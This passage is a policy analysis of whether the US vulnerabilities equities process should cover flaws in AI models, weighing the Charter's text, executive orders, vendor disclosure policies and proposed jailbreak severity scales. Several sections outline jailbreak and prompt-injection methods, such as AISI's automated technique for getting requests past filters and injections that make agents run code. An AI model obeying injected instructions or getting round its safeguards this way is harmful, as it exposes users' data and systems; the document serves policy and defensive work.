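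Dempsey and Andrew Grotto went further in a 2021 working paper. They reasoned that AI models are software programs, so their flaws are in key ways a subset of cyber vulnerabilities. They argued that many people won't realise a security policy applies to AI if it doesn't mention AI, but that a separate set of AI rules would cut the subject off from the people who already handle security flaws. They proposed assuming that existing policies cover AI and, for the time being, amending or interpreting those policies to say so. Grotto and two other colleagues had argued that AI risks should count as extensions of other digital risks "unless proven otherwise", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to leave AI out.

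The policies Dempsey listed all concern vendor disclosure, procurement or the government's own use of AI. For example, he suggested that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could state that its directive on disclosure programmes in federal agencies includes AI. He didn't mention equities review. In a disclosure programme, an outsider reports a flaw to an organisation that has every reason to want it fixed, whereas in an equities case the government has found the flaw itself and may want it to stay open. Dempsey's default therefore helps in interpreting the Charter, but he proposed it for a setting where the organisation receiving the report gains nothing from keeping the flaw secret.

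Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, though Dempsey helped organise the workshop they reported on. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme on technology and geopolitics held the workshop in July 2022, with participants from industry, universities and government. Musser and colleagues recommended that researchers, security practitioners and AI organisations "actively experiment" with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI flaws. None of their recommendations mentions the equities process. The closest is that American agencies with authority over cybersecurity should clarify how AI fits into their rules.

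The participants generally avoided proposing sweeping legal changes, and advocates of inclusion have to take the report's reasons for caution seriously. Fixing a model may mean retraining it at great expense, and the retrained model may perform worse on harmless inputs. A flaw may also exist in only one version of a model that its owner keeps updating. And people disagree about what counts as an attack. For example, someone who wears sunglasses makes facial recognition less accurate, but may only be avoiding the sun.

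There seems to be no explicit proposal from 2025 or 2026 to amend the American process to cover flaws in AI systems. The closest is Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), which calls for updates to the VEP and describes how the security company presented its ideas at a White House consultation in June. Rapid7 was concerned about how many ordinary bugs AI systems can now find. Submissions for CVE numbers had already grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, which it attributed to discovery at human speed. Updating the VEP to handle this volume could help the board deal with more cases without settling whether a jailbreak counts as a case. The argument for including AI flaws therefore rests on inference from work on related subjects, and it hasn't had the scrutiny that a formal proposal would attract.

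### What federal policy already requires

Federal policy has moved in the same direction without naming the equities process. In June 2025, Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), gave the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to bring "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' "existing processes and interagency coordination mechanisms for vulnerability management".

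An advocate would say that this describes the VEP, an existing interagency mechanism that deals with vulnerabilities. All three officials and the Office of Management and Budget, with which they had to coordinate, have representatives on the Equities Review Board. The NSA, which runs the VEP's secretariat, is part of the Defense Department.

The rest of the sentence covers incident tracking, response and reporting, and the sharing of "indicators of compromise", which are traces, such as a file's fingerprint or a server's address, that show an attacker has got into a system. Defenders use these after an attack, whereas an equities case usually concerns a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. The order's exemption for national security systems applies to the government's own systems, so it would not excuse the NSA from dealing properly with a flaw it found in a commercial chatbot.

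On balance, the order allows but doesn't require the three officials to send model flaws to the board. It also doesn't require them to report publicly what they changed, so outsiders can't easily tell how they interpreted the order. Executive Order 14409, issued a year later, was an obvious place to clarify this, but it left out the equities process.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) dealt more directly with sharing information about AI flaws. According to *What the U.S. AI Action Plan Means For Cyber Defenders*, a summary by the cloud security company Wiz, the Department of Homeland Security was to share data on known AI vulnerabilities, write guidance on responding to them, and set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could exchange information about threats to AI. *The White House AI Action Plan*, by the security company Tenable, adds that the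 plan recommended revising CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks to account for AI.

A department that shares known AI flaws has to decide which ones to share. For ordinary software, the Equities Review Board makes that decision when a flaw is new and an agency wants to keep it. An advocate can fairly argue that the plan needs a similar procedure for AI. But "known" may refer only to flaws already in circulation. If so, an agency could follow the plan and still keep its own discoveries secret. Gold Eagle, which the White House set up under existing authorities, doesn't settle whether "known" includes those discoveries.

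### The Charter as an advocate reads it

The opening statement of purpose in the U.S. government's Charter offers the strongest textual support for including AI flaws. It applies the policy to vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include a chatbot, and it applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. That wording would cover a report from an outside company, such as Amazon's about Fable 5, which the annex might leave out because it refers to a flaw that the government "discovers".

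The list of covered products is also broad. A hosted chatbot is a commercial information system, and a model that a contractor builds for an agency would be a government product. An open-weight model is less clearly covered, because its developer may publish the weights without the training code or data, but it resembles open-source software in that anyone can download and run it.

The definition of a vulnerability requires more interpretation. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward invoices clearly breaches confidentiality, and poisoned training data damages the integrity of a model's answers. A jailbreak is harder to fit, since a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin has neither exposed nor altered anybody's data. An advocate would reply that a weakness counts if it "could be exploited" *or* affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Charter also gives "internal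 controls" as one of its three examples of where weaknesses occur, and a filter that blocks requests about toxins is a control inside the system. The drafters, writing in 2017, presumably had something else in mind, and opponents can cite the Charter's list of exclusions in reply.

The requirement that the vendor be unaware of the flaw is also hard to apply, because every large developer knows that people can jailbreak its models. If this general knowledge counted as awareness, no jailbreak would qualify. An advocate would answer that Microsoft also knows that Windows contains undiscovered bugs, and nobody concludes that every new Windows bug is already known. This is convincing for a technique the developer has never seen, but less so for another variation on a familiar trick, such as placing a forbidden request in a new piece of fiction.

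On this reading, the Charter already covers many prompt injections and backdoors, and arguably some jailbreaks. But the agency that finds a flaw also initially decides whether to submit it. An agency that wants to keep the flaw secret has an incentive to choose the narrow reading, and the other agencies can't object to a case they don't know about. The possibility of a broad reading is therefore not enough, and Dempsey's advice to mention AI expressly applies more strongly here than to the disclosure programmes he was writing about.

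### The amendments it would take

The Charter is an executive policy, so a president could amend it without waiting for Congress.

The first change would be to adopt a definition of vulnerability that includes learned behaviour. Musser and colleagues used one from the CERT guide to coordinated disclosure, which defines a vulnerability as a set of "conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a written or unwritten security policy. A model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email easily fits this definition. A jailbreak also fits if the developer's rules on what the model may help with count as a security policy.

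Such a definition would need a threshold, or agencies would have to file a case whenever an employee got a chatbot to give a rude answer. The amended text could limit review to flaws that work reliably and either expose data, give control of a system, or unlock seriously dangerous help across many requests. The 31 classes that Alhajjar and colleagues identified could serve as a checklist, though a flaw's class doesn't indicate how severe it is.

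Bringing AI flaws into the equities process would go further than many companies do. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors (2025)* examined 264 vendors and found that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, against 90% for flaws described in traditional security terms, and vendors seldom accepted jailbreaks. Some 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws, so an agency that decided to disseminate one might have trouble finding someone to tell. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) points out that flaws such as model poisoning fall outside established catalogues like CVE, so the secretariat would also need another way to recognise that two agencies had submitted the same jailbreak in different words.

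Hosted models, which run on a company's servers and are used over the internet, need their own rule. The developer can change the model overnight for everyone, without users installing a patch, and can remove a flaw by accident while updating something else. A submission would have to record the model's version, the date, the settings and how often the attack worked. An annual review of a restricted flaw is too infrequent if the company replaces the model every few months, so the agency should have to retest the flaw and report back after each major update.

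The rule should also define who counts as the vendor. If a bank's AI assistant runs on another company's model, both companies can reduce the risk from a flaw, so in many cases the government should tell both about it.

A third amendment would limit non-disclosure agreements. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can offer the government early access to their most capable models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", but the order leaves the terms open. A broad agreement could stop government testers from warning a second developer whose model had the same flaw. It could also keep a flaw out of review under the Charter's exception for partner agreements.

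Secrecy terms are already common in developers' programmes for reporting flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* contrasts two run by Anthropic. The programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is tightly restricted. The one for cyber jailbreaks, opened after the Fable 5 suspension, lets anyone report a flaw without signing a non-disclosure agreement and publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. AI Frontiers attributes the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk.

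An amended Charter could forbid agencies from signing any agreement that prevents them from submitting a flaw for review or warning other affected developers. It could also close the gap for flaws that developers report to the government in confidence, by barring agencies from exploiting them without the board's approval. Developers might well insist on that second rule. They give access voluntarily, and a company that expected the CIA to search its confidential reports for flaws to exploit would soon stop sending them.

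The last amendment would bring CAISI's expertise to the board. CAISI could already speak through Commerce's seat, but the department's representative might not consult it. CAISI's testers could run a submitted jailbreak against other companies' models and tell the board how many it affects, which is the question officials most needed to answer about Fable 5. An advisory seat would be better than a voting one, which would give Commerce a second vote. Draft legislation on Senator Mark Warner's website, U.S. Senate (2026), offers one model. It provides for a board that combines members chosen by the NSA's director and the Treasury secretary, among others, with outside experts, including people who design tests for AI models. Outsiders would need security clearances to see equities cases. CAISI's staff would be easier to include because they already work for the government.

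### Whether review would delay urgent warnings

The most practical objection is that review takes time. If CAISI had had to consult ten departments before telling OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, users would have been exposed for longer with no benefit, since nobody involved wanted to keep the flaws secret.

Much of this objection disappears if the Charter's exemption for security research lets CAISI's ordinary work continue. An amendment should state that the exemption covers this work, because testers would otherwise have to rely on a lawyer's view of whether a government evaluation counts as "security research". The Charter also allows the government to give mitigation advice, so it could advise a bank to disconnect its AI assistant from customer records while the board was still deliberating.

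The remaining flaws are those found by agencies that do not do security research and have not decided what to do about them. For these, an amended Charter could require review only of decisions to restrict. An agency could then warn a developer immediately and notify the secretariat afterwards, but it would have to justify staying silent to the other agencies.

The intelligence agencies would have a reasonable complaint about same-day disclosure to developers. Under the present rules they can object before a disclosure, and a warning can't be taken back. If the Energy Department found a prompt injection that the NSA was already using against a foreign weapons programme, a same-day call to the developer could end the operation before anyone at the NSA knew about the call. A short hold, perhaps of one day, would give the intelligence agencies a chance to object, but some developers would hear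 a day late about flaws that no agency wanted to use.

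## The case for limiting the process to software code

A narrow rule would send flaws in the software that runs a model, such as a missing password check, to the Equities Review Board and leave out flaws in the model itself. People who disagree about jailbreaks can agree that a missing password check is an ordinary bug, and that an agency that finds one should submit it. Nobody seems to have published this rule as a proposal for the equities process. The best arguments for it come from a related dispute over whether a model can have a CVE number, and some of them are weaker when applied to equities cases.

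### Bugs in the software around the model

An inference server is a program that holds a model in memory and answers requests sent over a network. Some of its bugs are very simple. A programmer may leave one of the server's network addresses open without a login. Or the server may fetch any web address a user supplies, so an attacker can make it contact a machine inside the company's network that he could not reach himself. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), such mistakes can let attackers get past a firewall, use up the owner's graphics processors or copy the model's weights.

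An agent framework connects a model to tools so that it can search files or run programs as well as write text. In frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise, users assemble a workflow from blocks, some of which execute code. If the framework passes text to one of these blocks without checking where the text came from, an attacker can run a program on the server by getting his own text into the workflow, such as with a doctored workflow file or a prompt injection. A prompt injection works because the model follows an instruction hidden in the text, but the framework's maintainers can still stop the attack in code, for example by isolating the block from the rest of the machine.

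The "pickle" file format, common among Python programmers, can hold instructions as well as a model's weights, and the program that loads the model carries out those instructions when it opens the file. A downloaded model can therefore take over a computer even if its weights are harmless. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* treats this as a flaw in the framework, because converting the file to a safe format removes the danger.

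The existing system copes well with such bugs. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, gave the example of a 2018 memory bug in Google's TensorFlow library, which received a CVE number like any other software bug. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* reported that the American cybersecurity agency had added a flaw in LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack.

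The best figures on the number of vulnerabilities in AI-related software come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. Google counted more than 1,500 disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, including 782 in agent frameworks and 212 in inference and serving software, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The total since January 2025 was 2,076, so those eight months produced well over twice as many as all of 2025.

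Google could confirm that attackers had exploited only a handful, and had seen no zero-day exploitation of AI infrastructure. That is mildly reassuring, but Google can report only the attacks it detects, and an intelligence service with a good zero-day tries to avoid detection. Criminals may also have little need for zero-days. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in November that attackers were still mostly exploiting known, unfixed problems (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). The counts show that this software contains many bugs, and an agency that looks for new ones will probably find some.

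### A LiteLLM bug under the Charter

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects a company's applications to the AI providers it uses, such as OpenAI and Google, and stores the keys to the company's accounts with them. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that LiteLLM did not properly check permissions before letting users change its configuration. Anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway could use this flaw, CVE-2026-35029, to load malicious code and take over the gateway, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*. Check Point told the maintainers privately, and version 1.83.9 fixes the flaw.

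If the NSA had found the flaw before the maintainers or the public knew of it, the flaw would have qualified for review under the existing definition. It is a weakness in a component of an information system, and the U.S. Government's Charter covers open-source software. The flaw came from a check missing from the code, not from the operator's settings. An NSA analyst could have named the product, the affected versions and the faulty function.

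The Treasury would probably have claimed an equity if banks were using LiteLLM. The NSA's own signals intelligence arm would probably have claimed one too, because every prompt passes through the gateway, which would make one at a foreign ministry an attractive target. Google warned that intruders who compromise AI gateways can read private prompts containing personal information or a company's source code.

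The board would then have asked how many people use the product. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports more than 90 million downloads a month, whereas Infosecurity Magazine gives a figure of almost 100,000. Either one figure is wrong or they count different things, but officials could find out which. An attacker first needs an account on the gateway, which reduces the danger from strangers. But the flaw has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, and many other products include LiteLLM, so some operators would not know they needed the patch. Attackers could also compare the old and new versions to see what had changed. Google says AI agents can now do this, then write and test an exploit.

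These questions are hard, but an engineer could estimate an answer to each. The board would probably have chosen to tell the maintainers, unless the NSA was already using the flaw against an important target. The NSA would have contacted them, they would have added the check, and operators would have installed the new version. If the NSA had found a jailbreak instead, its analyst would have had trouble naming the faulty function, and perhaps the affected versions. The process is built around repair, but a patch for a jailbreak might not stop the same attack in different words.

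### NVIDIA's test for a CVE

NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether to give a model a CVE number. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique enough to this model that a number would help users identify and fix it, rather than only restate that all models are open to a certain kind of attack. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It makes an exception for deliberately poisoned models, because the altered weights are a specific file that defenders can track.

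On this view, a model that answers a jailbreak is applying its weights as trained, and the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile request. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets database commands past a website that should have filtered them out. The database executes the commands correctly, and the website gets the CVE because its programmers made the mistake.

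The comparison is good, but it only moves the flaw to a different part of the product. OpenAI and Anthropic run both the model and the application around it. If a chatbot's filters fail, then under NVIDIA's reasoning the chatbot could have a CVE even though its weights could not. The Fable 5 jailbreak fits this description well, since it got past that product's own safeguards. The argument applies better to open-weight models, which people can run without an application around them.

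NVIDIA was also writing about CVE numbers, which help users find out what to repair, not about whether to tell the vendor. Google noted that cloud companies often repair flaws that AI tools have found in their services without requesting a number. An agency could still have faced a hard decision about whether to report one of those flaws. Failing NVIDIA's test is therefore weak evidence that a flaw does not belong before the board.

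NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this question. It sells chips that many AI companies depend on and publishes its own models, and a long public list of model vulnerabilities might make corporate customers hesitate. But NVIDIA also writes AI frameworks, which would still receive CVEs under its proposal, so its argument is not purely self-serving.

### The Charter's exclusions applied to a jailbreak

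Opponents of including jailbreaks have better support in the Charter itself, which excludes four things from the evaluation. Its repeated references to devices and engineering tools suggest that the drafters had in mind equipment such as routers and industrial controllers, so both sides have to interpret the exclusions somewhat loosely to apply them to a chatbot.

The process excludes devices that are badly configured or set up to favour ease of use over security. The clearest AI examples are servers that their operators have left open. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a basic form of login. If the software offers a login and the operator never switched it on, there is no flaw to report to the vendor.

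An opponent could extend this to jailbreaks, since developers choose how strict to make their filters. Fable 5's new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, so the old setting arguably favoured ease of use. The best reply is that the exclusion makes sense when the person exposed to the risk can change the setting. A hospital that uses a hosted chatbot cannot retrain the developer's classifier. A weakness in the product as shipped is the developer's responsibility, even if it results from a deliberate trade-off.

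The strongest textual support for limiting the process to software code is its exclusion for misuse of available features. Google's November report described hackers linked to North Korea who edited a settings file in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that the tool downloaded malware whenever it started. The tool was following its settings. A jailbreak similarly uses the text box for its normal purpose. Amazon's researchers, for example, got around Fable 5's safeguards by presenting security work as ordinary programming help.

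But attackers also enter SQL injections through an ordinary form field, and engineers still treat SQL injection as a vulnerability because it defeats a restriction the website was supposed to enforce. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests and adds a filter has also built a restriction. This reply is persuasive for an attack that uses strange text no customer would write, but much less so for Amazon's technique, where the attacker's request may look exactly like a customer's.

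The exclusion for abusing engineering tools hardly affects jailbreaks. It does cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it until it stops refusing, because retraining is a normal engineering method and the result is a model with fewer restrictions. It should not extend to AISI's automated method for finding jailbreaks, though an opponent might argue that the method is a kind of script. Security researchers also use automated tools to find bugs in browsers, and nobody thinks this disqualifies the bugs.

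The Charter also excludes the discovery that a system has no security features by design. A raw model with no safety training and no filters is such a system, so its willingness to answer dangerous questions would not be a vulnerability. A jailbreak, however, gets past a refusal that the developer intended. Opponents of covering jailbreaks then have to argue that a refusal is not a *security* feature, because it protects the public from the user rather than the user's data from an intruder. This argument is serious, and jailbreaks face the same difficulty under the Charter's definition of a vulnerability. The best answer is that Anthropic invited government testers to attack these refusals before release, and the Commerce Department treated getting past them as a national security problem. Both actions are hard to explain if the safeguards do not matter to security.

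### Whether knowing about a type of attack makes every example known

If one unpublished prompt were enough to make a flaw new, an employee who reworded an old jailbreak would have a zero-day to submit. This is an objection to the argument, which an advocate of inclusion would make, that a developer's general awareness of jailbreaks does not make each new one known.

Ordinary vulnerability management avoids this problem by separating three levels. Spring and colleagues distinguish a category of weakness, a specific flaw in a product, and an individual machine that runs the product. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, is a category that programmers have understood for decades. A new overflow in a browser can still be a zero-day, because the CVE system and the Charter both mainly cover flaws in products.

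A supporter of the narrow rule can answer that a jailbreak doesn't correspond to a specific flaw in a product. Correcting one line of code may stop ten different exploits for the same overflow. Ten jailbreak prompts may have no such line in common, which leaves only the general category of jailbreaks and a set of examples. This is a good objection to treating single prompts as vulnerabilities.

The CVE system has a precedent for something in between. MD5 is a formula that computes a short fingerprint of a file, and researchers discovered how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. This weakness has a CVE number, even though it is in the mathematics and can't be removed by correcting the code. The CVE rules also allowed a single number for a communications protocol if it could not be used securely.

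An agency could describe a jailbreak at a similar level by recording the technique, the product and version it works against, and how often it succeeds. AISI's automated method and Amazon's way of rephrasing security work could both meet that standard, though Amazon's success rate is not public. A prompt that worked once would not meet it. "Not publicly known" would then refer to a repeatable technique against a named product. The Charter doesn't include this definition, so without an amendment the submitting agency could choose whichever reading suited it.

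### Findings that testers intend to disclose

Supporters of limiting the process to software code can point to the Charter's exemption for findings that researchers intend to disclose rapidly. The exemption probably already covers CAISI's ordinary work, and the Charter does not apply to AISI, which is British. Judging by the public record, extending the process to model flaws would therefore add paperwork but change little else.

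But the public record leaves out flaws that an agency has found and may want to keep secret, which are the cases the board exists to decide. Covering AI models would add almost no work if intelligence agencies have found no such flaws in them, but if the agencies have found many, leaving the models out means that nobody else reviews the decision to keep those flaws secret.

The exemption also depends on the finder's intentions, which can change. Suppose a CAISI tester plans to tell a developer about a new prompt injection, but a colleague from the NSA asks her to wait because it works against a foreign target. She no longer intends to disclose it rapidly, so the exemption should no longer apply. An infrastructure flaw would then go to the secretariat, but under a code-only rule the two of them could decide by themselves whether to delay disclosing the prompt injection.

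Testing by the NSA, which takes part in the early-access arrangements under Executive Order 14409, raises a similar difficulty. If NSA staff find a jailbreak while testing a model, they may well plan to tell the developer, but their agency could also use it. The narrow rule would be easier to defend if it required all government testers to report model flaws to developers by default. Model flaws would then stay off the board's agenda, but whoever found them would not have discretion over whether to report them.

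### How well model flaws fit existing practice

Spring and colleagues, who worked at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Their paper is a thought experiment, so it has no data on how such a system would perform. It describes how a security team would handle flaws in learning algorithms, and then in individual trained models, from discovery and the first report to disclosure and response. They concluded that the numbers could help connect academics who publish attacks on machine learning with the people who run the systems, but that some of the problems might require a new approach to managing vulnerabilities or to building these systems.

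The CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quoted in 2020 weaken the claim that a model flaw cannot be a vulnerability by definition. NVIDIA describes CVE policy as requiring a breach of a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability guarantee, but the 2020 rules were much looser. They did not strictly define a vulnerability, and if a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, everyone else had to treat it as one. A developer could therefore have made a jailbreak count as a vulnerability by calling it one.

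One argument for limiting the process to software code is that security teams have dealt with very few flaws in algorithms, as opposed to flaws in the code that implements them. The last was probably the MD5 weakness in 2008. An algorithm flaw is the closest precedent for a model flaw, and few people on the board's staff are likely to have handled one.

RAND's research also supports the narrow rule. Alhajjar and colleagues trace many of their 31 classes of AI vulnerability to basic properties of a model's data, architecture and training goals. These weaknesses can persist across versions of a model, and the researchers advise developers to manage some of them as structural risks instead of treating them as bugs to patch. They also recommend testing with repeated and randomised attacks, since an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Unlike a submission about the LiteLLM flaw,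 a submission about a model flaw would need a success rate and an account of how the agency measured it.

But the RAND team called for clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and integrating them into established vulnerability management. It compared them to architectural weaknesses in traditional computers, which can also survive for many versions. Supporters of the narrow rule can fairly say that the criteria should come first.

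The companies that would receive the government's reports have already had to decide what they will accept. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the updated version of *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, counted which AI flaws the vendors' policies placed in and out of scope:

| Type of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope |
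|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers or outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Google said it rejected jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and it may be infeasible to prevent them all. OpenAI said that problems in a model were not separate vulnerabilities that it could fix directly. Across all types of AI flaw, seven vendors excluded some reports because the model was behaving as expected, and eight because the reports did not show enough impact. If a government reported a jailbreak to one of these companies through its normal reporting channel, the company might reject the report.

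These numbers are small, though. The policies contain only 11 mentions of jailbreaking and date from August 2025 or earlier, well before the Fable 5 dispute. Many of the policies also concern what a company will pay for, and a company that won't pay an outside researcher for a jailbreak may still want to hear about one from the NSA. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI, that took AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel, and Google had a dedicated programme for reports of abuse.

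The survey poses a bigger problem for the narrow rule, because vendors do not divide flaws into code and models. They accept most prompt injections and reject most jailbreaks, although both exploit what a model has learned. They seem to decide by whether the attack exposes data or gives somebody access they should not have. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had no policy on AI flaws but still patched one that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent.

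An official applying a code-only rule to the Cursor flaw would have to decide whether it lay in the model that obeyed the injected instruction or in the editor that let the model run the code. NVIDIA would blame the editor, and that seems right, because the editor's programmers could restrict what the agent could do. A workable code-only rule would therefore cover any flaw that somebody can fix in code, including flaws that an attacker exploits by fooling a model. It would include many of the prompt injections that worry banks and ministries, but exclude jailbreaks that only get a chatbot to write something its developer forbade.

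## The case for a separate process for AI model flaws

If jailbreaks stay off the Equities Review Board's agenda, somebody else has to deal with the dangerous ones. The argument for a specialised body is mostly practical. Assessing a jailbreak means running it many times to see how often it works, trying it on other companies' models, and judging whether the answers would help an attacker who already has a search engine and some free tools. Few people who handle equities cases are likely to have done this. A new body could also avoid the dispute over the Charter's definition of a vulnerability, because its founders could write jailbreaks into its remit.

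Jailbreaks also tend to affect several companies at once. A May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, called universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center issued an advisory on two jailbreak techniques that worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral, according to The Hacker News' *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025). Under the Charter, the submitting agency is to inform "the vendor", but these techniques affected at least seven vendors.

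### A standing process at CAISI and the NSA

CNAS published a proposal by Ben Hayum on 26 June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline. Hayum argued that officials needed a predictable way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is before they respond, and recommended that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process to do this.

Suppose a university team reports that a certain passage of text makes a chatbot ignore its rules. CAISI and NSA staff would receive the report, reproduce the attack and variants of it, and test it on other developers' models. They would then grade the risk, coordinate information sharing within the government, and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger.

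The government's response would depend on the grade. A patch would be enough for some jailbreaks, but worse ones might require the developer to rework its safeguards, admit only users with a verified identity, or withdraw the model from the public. Officials could also protect the likely victims. For example, if a jailbreak made hacking easier for many more people, officials could help the owners of exposed systems secure them.

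CNAS's list of tasks for the process does not include telling the developer about a flaw, although a patch requires it. This is probably an oversight, since Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak that prompted the proposal. But a final version would have to specify when to tell the developer, because an agency that wanted to use a jailbreak would benefit from any delay.

CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The advantage can shift quickly. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak against its defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A month later, AISI had its automated method for finding jailbreaks from the outside.

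An attacker normally learns very little from a refusal, because it doesn't show how close the attempt came to succeeding. AISI's researchers got round this by distorting a batch of forbidden requests until some of them got past the filters. They then adjusted the attack text to raise the share that got through, and gradually removed the distortion until the attack worked on requests in plain language. Even a developer that had set its filters only a month earlier would have wanted to know about this attack.

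### Grading a jailbreak

CNAS would grade each jailbreak on four axes. Universality is the range of requests it works on. Depth is whether it lasts for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks are the dangerous answers or actions it makes available. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

Two hypothetical cases show how the axes work. In the first, testers at a government laboratory write a long prompt that makes a chatbot answer questions about nerve agents, pathogens and hacking, but only in reply to a single message. Some of the answers contain help that a trained chemist could not find elsewhere, and nobody outside the laboratory has the prompt. In the second, someone posts a short prompt on a public forum. The prompt makes a coding agent spend hours looking for old, well-known flaws in websites and breaking in through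 them, which free tools can already do.

| Axis | Laboratory passage | Forum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Highest: many requests in several fields | Middle: many requests in one field |
| Depth | Lowest: a single exchange | Highest: a long task as an agent |
| Unlocks | Highest: severe harm otherwise out of reach | Lowest: help already available elsewhere |
| Diffusion | Lowest: one expert team | Highest: anyone can copy the prompt |

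Most people would consider the laboratory passage worse, but CNAS doesn't explain how to combine the grades. The diffusion grade is also the least certain of the four, because the laboratory can't know whether a foreign team has found the same passage.

Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5 came back, does combine its scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic based it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

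A scorer adds up four numbers. Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, and breadth measures how many kinds of attack it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is the effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The forum prompt would therefore rank at the bottom, even though anyone can copy it. Because the scale doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons, it could grade the laboratory passage only for its help with hacking.

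Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because existing scanners detect the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it makes the score depend partly on other companies' products.

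The safeguards on those products vary a great deal. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had broken the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. If jailbroken rival models count as tools an attacker already has, one company's weak safeguards lower the score of flaws in every other company's models.

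The draft would also have favoured Anthropic, its publisher, in June. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so it would presumably have scored the capability gain at or near zero. The Commerce Department might have scored it much higher. Under the draft, a scorer may raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may never lower it. However, the draft names nobody to settle a dispute about the calculation itself.

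In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the new scale also has four components, each scored from zero to three, and that the score for capability gain limits the effect of the others. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. A shared scale would make it harder for two companies to give the same jailbreak very different grades, but a company could still grade flaws in its own product too leniently.

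### What the CNAS process leaves out

In an equities process, an agency that wants to use a flaw must argue with agencies that want it fixed. CNAS gives a role only to CAISI and the NSA. The Treasury, for example, would have no say about a jailbreak that endangered banks. CAISI could argue for disclosure, but it may be too weak to prevail against the NSA. *Policy Pulse* reported in July that CAISI had just lost its third director in six months.

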